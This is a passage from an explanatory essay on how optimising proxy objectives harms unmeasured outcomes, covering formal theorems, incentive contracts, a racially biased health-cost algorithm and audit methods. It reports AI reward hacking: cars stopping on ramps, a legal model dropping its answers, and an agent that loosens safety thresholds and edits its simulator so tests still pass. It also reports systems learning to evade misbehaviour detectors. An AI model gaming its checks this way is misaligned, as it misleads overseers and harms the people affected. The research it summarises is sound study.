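| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and the true value rise together while there is spare room, until the state reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible. After that, every further gain in the proxy lowers the true value.

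The marginal value of each feature explains why. A feature's marginal value is how much V gains when that feature gets one more unit of the limited resource, which here equals 1 divided by twice the feature's current level. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four marginal values are 0.1, so small trades barely change V. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the marginal value of revenue is about 0.07 and that of diversity is 0.5, so moving a little of the resource from diversity to revenue loses about seven times as much V as it gains. Nearly a third of the total fall in V happens as the proxy gains its last 0.14 points.

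The service has lost all its diversity and community well-being, but its true value has barely changed, from 14 to 14.1. Someone who compared only those two totals would conclude that the system had done almost nothing, because the loss shows only in the two omitted features. In the notation used for the city's crime figures, U = V + X, the error X is minus the sum of diversity and well-being. It rises from −10 to 0, which accounts for almost all of the proxy's improvement.

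The same system looks much worse if it begins at (3, 3, 6, 6). The true value starts at 18, climbs to 20 and then falls to 14.1, while the proxy rises from 6 to 14.1. The final state is identical in both cases, so whether the company ends up better off depends on the true value it started with.

It also depends on the proxy's weights. If the designers count revenue three times as heavily as quality, the search ends at about (9.5, 3.2, 0, 0), with a true value of 12.6, so even the company that began at 14 ends up worse off.

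### When the damage has no limit

The recommender can't do unlimited harm. Four numbers that are zero or more and whose squares add up to 100 must sum to at least 10, so V never ends below 10, whatever the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 is about worlds without such protection. It states that two conditions are equivalent:

- For every number v, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ v is compact.
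- For every number v, every continuous proxy that omits some features and rises with the rest, and every omitted feature, full optimisation leaves V at or below v if that feature's lower bound is low enough.

A set of points like these is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Roughly, the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The set in the first condition is defined without the lower bounds, which matters later.

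*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates the theorem with a world that has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The left side of the constraint increases with each feature, even below zero, so lowering beauty always leaves room for more happiness, and beauty can fall to its lower bound.

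| Lower bound on beauty | Happiness at the end | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.248 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.285 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.320 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.322 | −5.68 |

Lowering the bound from −5 to −10 reduces beauty by 5 units and increases happiness by about 0.002 units. Each further cut increases happiness by even less, but the system still makes it. With a low enough bound, the true value can end below any number you choose.

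The proof of this half of the theorem uses the same method as the proof of Theorem 1. For any standard v, compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the possible states that meet v. If the omitted feature can go lower than it is in that state, the system can reduce it and use the freed resource to raise the proxy score. The new state scores higher than every state that meets v, so it fails v. The search ends in a state that scores at least as high as this new one, so that state fails v too.

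Neth also gives a case where compactness doesn't hold. The true value is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Each unit taken from x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, however low x already is. Trading x for y therefore always increases the true value, so a system that ignores x still acts correctly.

The two worlds differ in whether features have diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each feature's marginal value falls towards zero as the feature grows. That is plausible for most things governments and companies provide. The hundredth hospital in a city adds less than the first, and building it takes money from schools that may need it more.

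### Why compactness is the wrong test

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why optimising a proxy so often makes things worse.

Compactness is too weak a condition because Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if a lower bound is low enough, and the real bounds may not be. Happiness and beauty satisfy compactness, but if beauty can't fall below 0 and the world starts at (2, 2), worth 4, full optimisation ends at 4.25. The result is slightly better than the start because beauty could fall by only 2.

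The condition is too strong because it excludes every outcome with a floor. If V can't fall below some number, every state satisfying C(s) ≤ 0 meets a low enough standard, and the set of those states is unbounded once you ignore the lower bounds. Average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 therefore fails the test. Neth shows how odd this is by using an S-shaped curve to squeeze x + y into the range between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same and the proxy still leads to the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds.

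Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could reply that their theorem is about unlimited losses, and an outcome with a floor can't fall without limit. That reply defends the theorem but makes it less useful to a health ministry or a social platform, for which a limited loss can still be serious.

In other models, outcomes can go badly wrong even when the true reward is bounded. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* confines the true reward to between −1 and 1 and assumes that the designer chooses the proxy without knowing the environment. It defines catastrophe as performance below a threshold that is no higher than what a policy chosen without that knowledge could achieve. In its example, an electricity company scores a software agent on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them,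 then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, but the risk of a huge blackout, which the objective omits, rises.

However, the general result in that paper relies on the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, except perhaps others in the same cluster. Designers who can generalise from a few examples would need to supply less information than the theorem implies.

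### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements for compactness, both of which take the real lower bounds into account.

*Minimal Balance* requires at least one omitted feature to be above its lower bound in every possible state where V is highest. Full optimisation puts all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so it can't end in a best state when this condition holds. The recommender meets the condition because its only best state is (5, 5, 5, 5).

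Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy is like a deal between some of them, and a fair deal would rarely leave everyone else with nothing. But the condition can fail when an omitted feature takes a lot of resources and adds little value. The best plan may give such a feature nothing anyway, in which case leaving it out does no harm.

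Almost every real policy misses the best possible state, so missing it is a mild complaint. *Actual Balance* instead compares the result with the starting point. It requires an omitted feature that starts above its lower bound, and whose fall to that bound would leave things worse than they were at the start, whatever happened to the other features. If such a feature exists, full optimisation must end in a worse state than the one it began in.

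A university department that counts publications might be an example. It can gain overall by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers will make up for a complete lack of significance.

We can test the recommender by setting one omitted feature, say diversity, to 0 and making everything else as good as possible. The other three features then share the room equally, so each is √(100/3), or about 5.8, and the true value is about 17.3. Setting well-being to 0 instead gives the same true value. Actual Balance therefore holds only if the starting value is above 17.3. It holds for a start at (3, 3, 6, 6), which is worth 18, but not for one at (2, 2, 5, 5), which is worth 14.

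This test is stricter than it needs to be. For example, a start at (2, 2, 6, 6) is worth 16 and fails Actual Balance, because a state with no diversity could be worth 17.3. But that state has plenty of well-being, which the system will also remove. Full optimisation of revenue plus quality ends at 14.1, so the company loses anyway. A better test would put all the omitted features at their lower bounds together. The recommender can then be worth at most 14.1, and any start above that loses. Neth's informal explanation is close to this version, but the formal definition uses a single feature.

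Neth also defines two measures of how much is at stake:

ideal proxy loss = highest possible V − V at the end

actual proxy loss = V at the start − V at the end.

| Start | V at the start | V at the end | Actual Balance | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5, 5) | 14 | 14.1 | Fails | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 | 14.1 | Fails | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 | 14.1 | Holds | 5.9 | 3.9 |

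Ideal proxy loss is the most value the company should give up to avoid using the proxy. If it could measure and maximise the true value by giving up less than 5.9 units, it should do that instead of fully optimising revenue and quality. Actual proxy loss helps a company decide whether to switch the system on at all. If it is negative, even full optimisation is better than doing nothing.

The two conditions also require less agreement about values than compactness does, which matters when V is meant to summarize many people's lives. Rescaling V can change compactness, as the S-shaped curve showed. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only a view about which states are best. Residents may agree that a city without parks or clinics would be worse than theirs, even if they could never agree on how much worse.

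### The same problem in employment contracts

Economists had worked out much of this for people thirty years earlier. In a principal–agent model, a principal pays an agent to do work that the principal can only partly observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when the work has several parts and some are hard to measure. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect teaching curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test, and wanted a fixed salary instead.

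Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. Their sharpest result concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how carefully it is done, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder is happy to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, and finds an hour of careful work exactly as tiring as an hour of fast work.

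Suppose the builder is willing to work 40 hours a week, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. With a fixed fee, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and follows the owner's request for 20 of each, so the job is worth 400. If the owner adds a one-dollar bonus for speed, the builder loses part of it with every hour spent on care, so all 40 hours go to speed and the job is worth nothing. A bigger bonus might get the builder to work more hours, but they would all go to speed too, so the owner does best by offering no bonus.

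That sudden collapse depends on the two kinds of work being perfect substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and the multitask model in the same family. It describes tasks as substitutes when effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and as complements when it makes further effort on the other easier.

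Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula takes this into account. If the principal can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, and the agent does some of both, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

B₁ − mB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks, and m is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Say a unit of basic skills is worth 10 and a unit of creative thinking is worth 8. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of creative thinking, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If it displaces one and a half units, the best bonus is −2, so the school should discourage further drilling. And if teaching basic skills makes creative thinking easier to teach, m is negative and the bonus should be higher than 10.

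An employer can pay a fixed salary, an option that is missing from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. This works because most builders and teachers do a decent job without a bonus for every part of it. A system trained from scratch to maximise a proxy has no such default behaviour, so without the reward it would have nothing to learn from.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems that fall between these cases. They assume that a system's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the designer's real goals, which the system has learned to some extent in training. The evaluation's share is λ, a number between 0 and 1. A quality with true importance w has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation gives it weight r, and only (1 − λ)w if the evaluation omits it.

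Suppose a system divides 100 units of effort between two equally important qualities, one evaluated and one omitted. Both r and w equal 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort it gets.

| λ | Effort on the evaluated quality | Effort on the omitted quality | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

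The bottom row is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case, where only the proxy counts. In the rows above it, the omitted quality gets less effort, but still some, because the first few units do so much good. When the first units do less good, the system may abandon an omitted quality even with λ below 1. Correlation between qualities reduces this neglect. For example, when the evaluation scores only accuracy, careful reasoning can improve clarity as well. Wang and Huang expect some neglect to remain unless the correlation is perfect.

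They also argue that omissions multiply as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in ways that neither does alone. If every tool and every pair needs a check, 10 tools require at least 55 checks and 100 tools require at least 5,050. A team that writes five checks per tool would cover about 91% of them with 10 tools and about 10% with 100.

A single score can reflect thousands of qualities, and the danger comes from how many it leaves out or weights wrongly. Wang and Huang argue that one judge assessing the whole result can't replace a separate check for each pair of tools, because a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge. This is unconvincing, because their own formula for what the designer wants is also a single number, a weighted sum of every quality. A system trained on exactly that number would neglect nothing.

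A proxy that includes every feature can still fail if its weights are badly wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) analyses proxies that rise with every feature but trade them off differently from the true outcome, and derives a condition under which such proxies can be catastrophic even when the features have limits. In the recommender, a proxy could include all four features but weight revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others. Full optimisation would then leave revenue at almost 10 and the rest at 0.1 each, for a true value of 10.3, barely above the worst possible final result.

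### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 1 describes where a search ends, but not how long it takes to get there. In practice, stopping early can avoid the harm. From the (3, 3, 6, 6) start, the recommender leaves users better off than before for the first 90% of the proxy's rise, and all the net harm comes in the last tenth. Neth accepts that the results concern only the long run, but adds that it would be foolish to hope we will all be dead before proxies fail.

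The system also has complete control in the model. Its search causes every change in the world, and it can convert any feature into any other through the shared resource. A real recommender can't turn all of a community's well-being into ad revenue, because friendships and local clubs exist outside the app. Such limits keep some omitted features well above their theoretical minimum, though outside events can also push them down.

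The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth suggests a partial repair in which each feature stands for its expected value. The theorems then still hold, but this ignores how risks combine. A plan under which hospitals and ambulances fail on the same day would look the same as one under which they fail on different days.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left the problem of combining many people's preferences to later work. They take V as given, so their theorems don't determine whose losses count for more. Their model also assumes that the people affected don't react. If a platform lets community life decay, its users may complain, leave or persuade a government to step in, and any of these could stop the decline long before it reaches its lowest point. Advertisers and content creators may oppose efforts to stop it, since they profit from the features the system rewards.

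## How left-out variables expose the gap

Much of the harm from a bad proxy falls on the things it leaves out, so an auditor can test the proxy by checking those things. A city can learn a lot about its crime count by surveying a few hundred residents, as long as it compares the right residents.

### The equal-score audit

The check has four steps:

1. List what the objective omits, including ingredients of the outcome, groups of people, places and times.
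2. Get a better measure of the outcome, Y, for a sample of cases. Y can be slow and expensive, because the auditor needs it only for the sample.
3. Choose a left-out variable, Z, and compare the average of Y across values of Z among cases with the same score.
4. Once the system is running, keep recording the left-out variables and look for any that drift towards an extreme.

The formal test belongs to step 3. If the score U captures the outcome, then anyone who knows a case's score learns nothing more about Y from Z:

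E[Y | U = u, Z = z] = E[Y | U = u] for every u and z.

Suppose the city's software turns recorded crime into a danger score for each district and assigns patrols based on that score. In some districts, residents distrust the police and rarely call them. The city asks residents of all the districts that score 50 what crimes they experienced last year. They describe 90 crimes per 1,000 residents in districts where people trust the police and 130 in districts where they don't. Both kinds of district get the same patrols, although the distrustful ones have 44% more crime.

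Comparing all the distrustful districts with all the trusting ones wouldn't show this, because one group might simply be more dangerous, and a good score would reflect that. Comparing districts with the same score removes the differences that the score already accounts for.

This is a test of calibration. An auditor could instead compare scores among cases with the same outcome, and might reach a different verdict. According to a survey reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course readings, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a score can't pass both tests except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with the same outcomes. Comparing outcomes at equal scores makes more sense when the score decides what people get, because people with equal scores then get equal treatment.

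A score can fail this test because its objective is wrong or because it was trained on too little data, which leaves something for Z to explain even when the target is right. To tell these apart, the auditor can run the comparison twice, once with Y and once with the quantity engineers trained the system to predict. If, among cases with the same score, Z helps explain Y but not the training target, the problem is the target, and a bigger model won't help.

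### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital, together with their medical records and insurance claims. The tool used the previous year's claims but not the patient's race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions as the better measure of need.

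| Among patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost of care the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost of care the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score passes the test for cost but fails it for health. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

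The manufacturer had trained the tool to predict medical spending because sicker people cost more to treat. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers such as transport and work, as well as distrust of the health system and unequal treatment within it. An accurate prediction of cost reproduces the effects of all of these. Excluding race from the tool's inputs didn't prevent this, because past spending already reflected race.

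Standard checks might not have caught the problem either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved cost as reliable and well measured. It traces the failure to the earlier decision to use cost as a proxy for need among people with unequal access to care.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, again without race. They then looked at the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest.

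| Target of the predictor | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the metric from total cost to chronic conditions selected a top group with nearly double the share of Black patients and 41% more chronic illness. That group accounted for about a quarter less spending, which matters only if the programme's purpose is to save money.

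A wrong target also changes which inputs are worth including. Engineers usually add any input that improves prediction, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how this can backfire when the target is a proxy. In the city's case, a district's location helps predict arrests because officers make more arrests where they patrol more. If location has little to do with who commits crime, dropping it could improve predictions of crime even while making predictions of arrests worse.

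The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Optum, the company behind the tool, still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said that the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide selection, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. But Obermeyer and colleagues had data showing that doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. A random draw from patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, too close to tell apart. Choosing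 the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9% and reached nearly twice as much chronic illness as the real programme did.

An audit like this needn't be large. Detecting a gap of one condition takes about 141 patients from each group near the threshold, using the earlier sample-size formula for life satisfaction and assuming a standard deviation of 3 conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for spotting the biased target on a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and found that the sample was large enough.

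### What has happened to such tools since

New York's regulators quickly wrote to Optum's parent company, telling it to show that the tool, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. FOX 5 NY quotes the letter in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In 2020 the consulting firm Milliman adopted the study's definition of bias to test its own risk models.

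The wider industry seems to have changed more slowly. After working with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues reported in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health system. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an organisation that pays for care described using algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found in 2024 that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models. It is unclear how many health systems still rank patients by predicted cost.

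Federal law now covers these tools, but mainly on the basis of their inputs. According to CustomsMobile (2024), a site that reproduces US regulations, health organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The tool in the 2019 study used age and sex, so this duty would probably apply to it. A tool without such inputs could predict cost and produce the same gap, but organisations would have no duty to identify it.

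Enforcement is also uncertain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted in 2025 that changing priorities and a reorganisation had made the government's intentions less clear. After a federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, the US health department announced in a June notice that the core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026).

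### Nine faulty objectives in four simulations

The hospital audit compared patients at one moment, with one version of the software, so it couldn't show how a gap changes as a system gets better at raising its score. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulations: road traffic that includes some self-driving cars, a pandemic, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation they wrote a "true" reward and one or more faulty proxies, nine proxies in all. They trained the systems only on the proxies but tracked both the proxy and true rewards.

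Some proxies included the right variables but gave them the wrong weights. Others used the wrong concept, such as speed instead of travel time. One had the wrong scope, because it measured traffic on only part of the road. Pan and colleagues then made the systems more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

| Fault | Proxy | Lowered true reward? | Abruptly? |
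|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Traffic: too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Wrong weights | Traffic: too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong weights | Pandemic: too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| Wrong weights | Riverraid: too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Wrong concept | Traffic: average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
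| Wrong concept | Pandemic: political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong concept | Riverraid: a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Wrong concept | Insulin: health risk in place of expected cost | Yes | No |
| Wrong scope | Traffic: speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases and the other faults in four of five, but nine cases are too few to support a general rule. A proxy marked "no" in the table can still do harm. Underweighting smooth movement in Riverraid did no harm as networks grew, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

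The clearest example involves self-driving cars that had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp, so the much more numerous highway drivers never had to brake. Invented figures show how average speed and average commute time can both rise. Suppose 20 cars each have three kilometres to travel, and one of them has to merge.

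| What the merging car does | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| Merges, and all 20 cars travel at 25 metres a second | 25 m/s | 120 seconds |
| Stops on the ramp and takes an hour, while the rest travel at 30 metres a second | 28.5 m/s while it waits | 275 seconds |

An auditor who compared travel times for highway cars and ramp cars would find the problem at once.

In the pandemic simulation, the system tightened or loosened social distancing rules. Its proxy counted infections and the severity of the rules but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, a result many governments would be happy with. But the strict rules came while hospitals still looked quiet, which Pan and colleagues think might cause public unrest. Political cost did get worse, but whether the policy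 was worse overall depends on how much weight that cost deserves.

The insulin simulation depends even more on such a judgement. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as low expected cost, taking the point of view of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive overall, even counting the emergency visits it prevented. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that put more emphasis on saving money. Spending more on insulin to protect health is therefore a failure in one paper and the goal in the other. An audit can show that two measures diverge, but somebody has to decide which one matters.

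Because the shifts are abrupt, a single audit can miss them. Testing the smaller traffic networks would have revealed no problem, and extending the trend would have predicted none in the larger ones. Engineers therefore need to repeat the audit after each upgrade.

### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

A high correlation wouldn't have given much warning either. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, and systems exploited the difference anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues built a definition of reward hacking on this pattern. It starts from a base policy, meaning an ordinary way of acting, such as typical human driving. It has two parts:

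- A quantity counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero across the situations and actions that the base policy produces.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy: J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where J(π, R) is the average true reward under policy π, with later rewards discounted.

The first part rules out silly cases, such as maximising the negative of the true reward, which would give terrible results without showing that a reasonable proxy had failed. The second part sets a natural bar, because an organisation whose optimised system does worse than ordinary practice should go back to that practice.

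Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five settings, including a chatbot and a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot also scores for standing in a sprinkler, because every tomato looks watered from there. Higher numbers are better, and each row has its own scale.

| Setting | True reward of the base policy | After training on the proxy | After training on the true reward |
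|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy made things worse than before.

Such a correlation does give some protection while behaviour stays close to normal. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove how much. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. If a new policy raises the proxy by g, then the true reward changes by at least

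rg − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. A policy that repeats a fraction f of the base policy's behaviour and drops the rest has D = 1/f − 1. The table uses a strong correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation.

| Share of ordinary behaviour kept | D | Worst possible change in true reward |
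|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | +0.8 |
| One third | 2 | +0.2 |
| One sixth | 5 | −0.4 |
| One eleventh | 10 | −1.0 |

If the new policy does things that the base policy never does, the guarantee disappears. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so data on ordinary driving provide almost no evidence about how useful average speed is as a metric when cars do.

The hospital's gap already existed in ordinary records, so auditors could have found it before anyone used the tool. The traffic gap appeared only after training had produced unusual behaviour. An equal-score audit on historical data can catch the first kind of gap, but finding the second requires new measurements of Y in cases that the optimised system itself produces.

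Laidlaw and colleagues' definition can also miss real damage, because its threshold is the base policy's performance. The online recommender in the earlier example lost all its diversity and community well-being while its total value barely changed, so by this definition no reward hacking occurred.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Language models show the same pattern. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, but left out whether the response contained an answer. They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

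| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Responses with a proper answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The training reward rose steadily throughout. From accuracy alone, a reader would have concluded that the model had lost its grasp of law, but the left-out variable shows that it had mostly stopped giving answers. Sahoo and Shenk trace this to a limit of 256 tokens per response. The reward kept rising with length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they reached it, and the answer, which had to come last, was cut off. Sahoo and Shenk don't yet know whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself, but testing it with a higher limit would help settle this.

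The experiment is artificial. No law firm would reward a model for jargon and length alone, and the model started out no better than chance. But the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues used a far more sensible objective, and a separate measure again showed a gap that the training score did not.

Sahoo and Shenk also show how a poor choice of Y can defeat the audit. They checked whether the case names in the trained model's responses looked plausible, and every name they extracted passed. But a plausible name doesn't establish that the case exists, which would require looking it up in a legal database.

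### Where the audit breaks down

Some outcomes have no better measure to compare a proxy with. The pandemic researchers could calculate political cost because they had written the formula for it, but a health minister has no such number. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a way of correcting faulty proxies in Pan and colleagues' simulations by asking which of two complete runs is better. Because asking enough human experts would have cost too much, the answers in its tests came from the true reward, which a real auditor doesn't have.

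A better measure may share the proxy's flaw. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills, so the hospital study's counts of 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions may understate the true gap. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a related problem with family medical history, which was underreported to different degrees by race. An algorithm that ignored race underpredicted Black participants' risk. Auditors can reduce this problem by using several measures with different weaknesses, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they added blood tests and blood pressure to the count of conditions.

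The hospital audit would have a gap even if it measured need perfectly. Judging the score by illness assumes, as health systems do, that the sickest patients gain most from extra care. If the programme cannot help some very sick patients, a score could pass the audit while places still go to the wrong people. Testing this assumption requires a trial of the programme.

A checking variable also stops being a check once developers add it to the objective. Suppose Sahoo and Shenk had added a bonus for including an answer line. The model could have earned it by writing "Yes" every time, which would be right on about half of a balanced set of questions. The answer rate would then have reached 100%, and the researchers would have learned nothing from it about the model's legal reasoning. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model to stand in for their chatbot's true reward, but they didn't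 train on it because they found that the chatbot could exploit that model as well. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that a system will learn to get round automatic detectors of bad behaviour if developers include them in training.

A variable left out for checking can become less reliable as a check even if it never enters the training code. Suppose an audit catches a faulty system 80% of the time. If a developer keeps retraining and each new version is equally faulty, the chance that at least one passes within ten attempts is 89%, assuming each audit uses a fresh sample. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a conscientious team would also retrain after a failed audit. The team should therefore count its attempts and keep some measures out of the process.

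Monitoring left-out features can also raise false alarms, because a feature can fall to its minimum without anyone being worse off. In the game Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less, so a monitor that counted enemies destroyed would have raised an alarm. But the true reward, the game score, went up because the planes survived longer and passed more checkpoints.

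Checking many variables makes false alarms likely. With 40 independent variables and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, an auditor should expect two alarms even if nothing is wrong, and has an 87% chance of at least one.

Looking for unusual behaviour without choosing particular variables has worked unevenly. Pan and colleagues built detectors that measured how far a system's actions had moved from those of a smaller system they trusted. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad system as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. Each detector scored close to or below 50% on at least one task. One reached 89% in a traffic simulation but 45% in the pandemic simulation, and another reached 88% in the pandemic simulation but 57% in a different traffic test.

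An alarm is a reason to measure Y in the affected cases before changing the system. Each measurement costs money, so an auditor should start with the left-out variables that people would mind losing and that compete with the objective for budget, time or attention.

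## What happened when social platforms and chatbots changed their metrics

Companies have replaced faulty metrics many times, usually without measuring the aggregate outcome before or after. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time and then to viewers' ratings, Facebook adopted a score for "meaningful social interactions", and OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training of ChatGPT. All three soon knew how people were responding to their products, but only Facebook seems to have tested whether its change made people better off, and its researchers found no difference.

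Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from the companies themselves, through blog posts, leaked documents and workshops. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up one workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. In a typical feed, models predict how likely a particular user is to click on each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

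score = w₁ × Pr(click) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Real formulas often have hundreds of further terms.

### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

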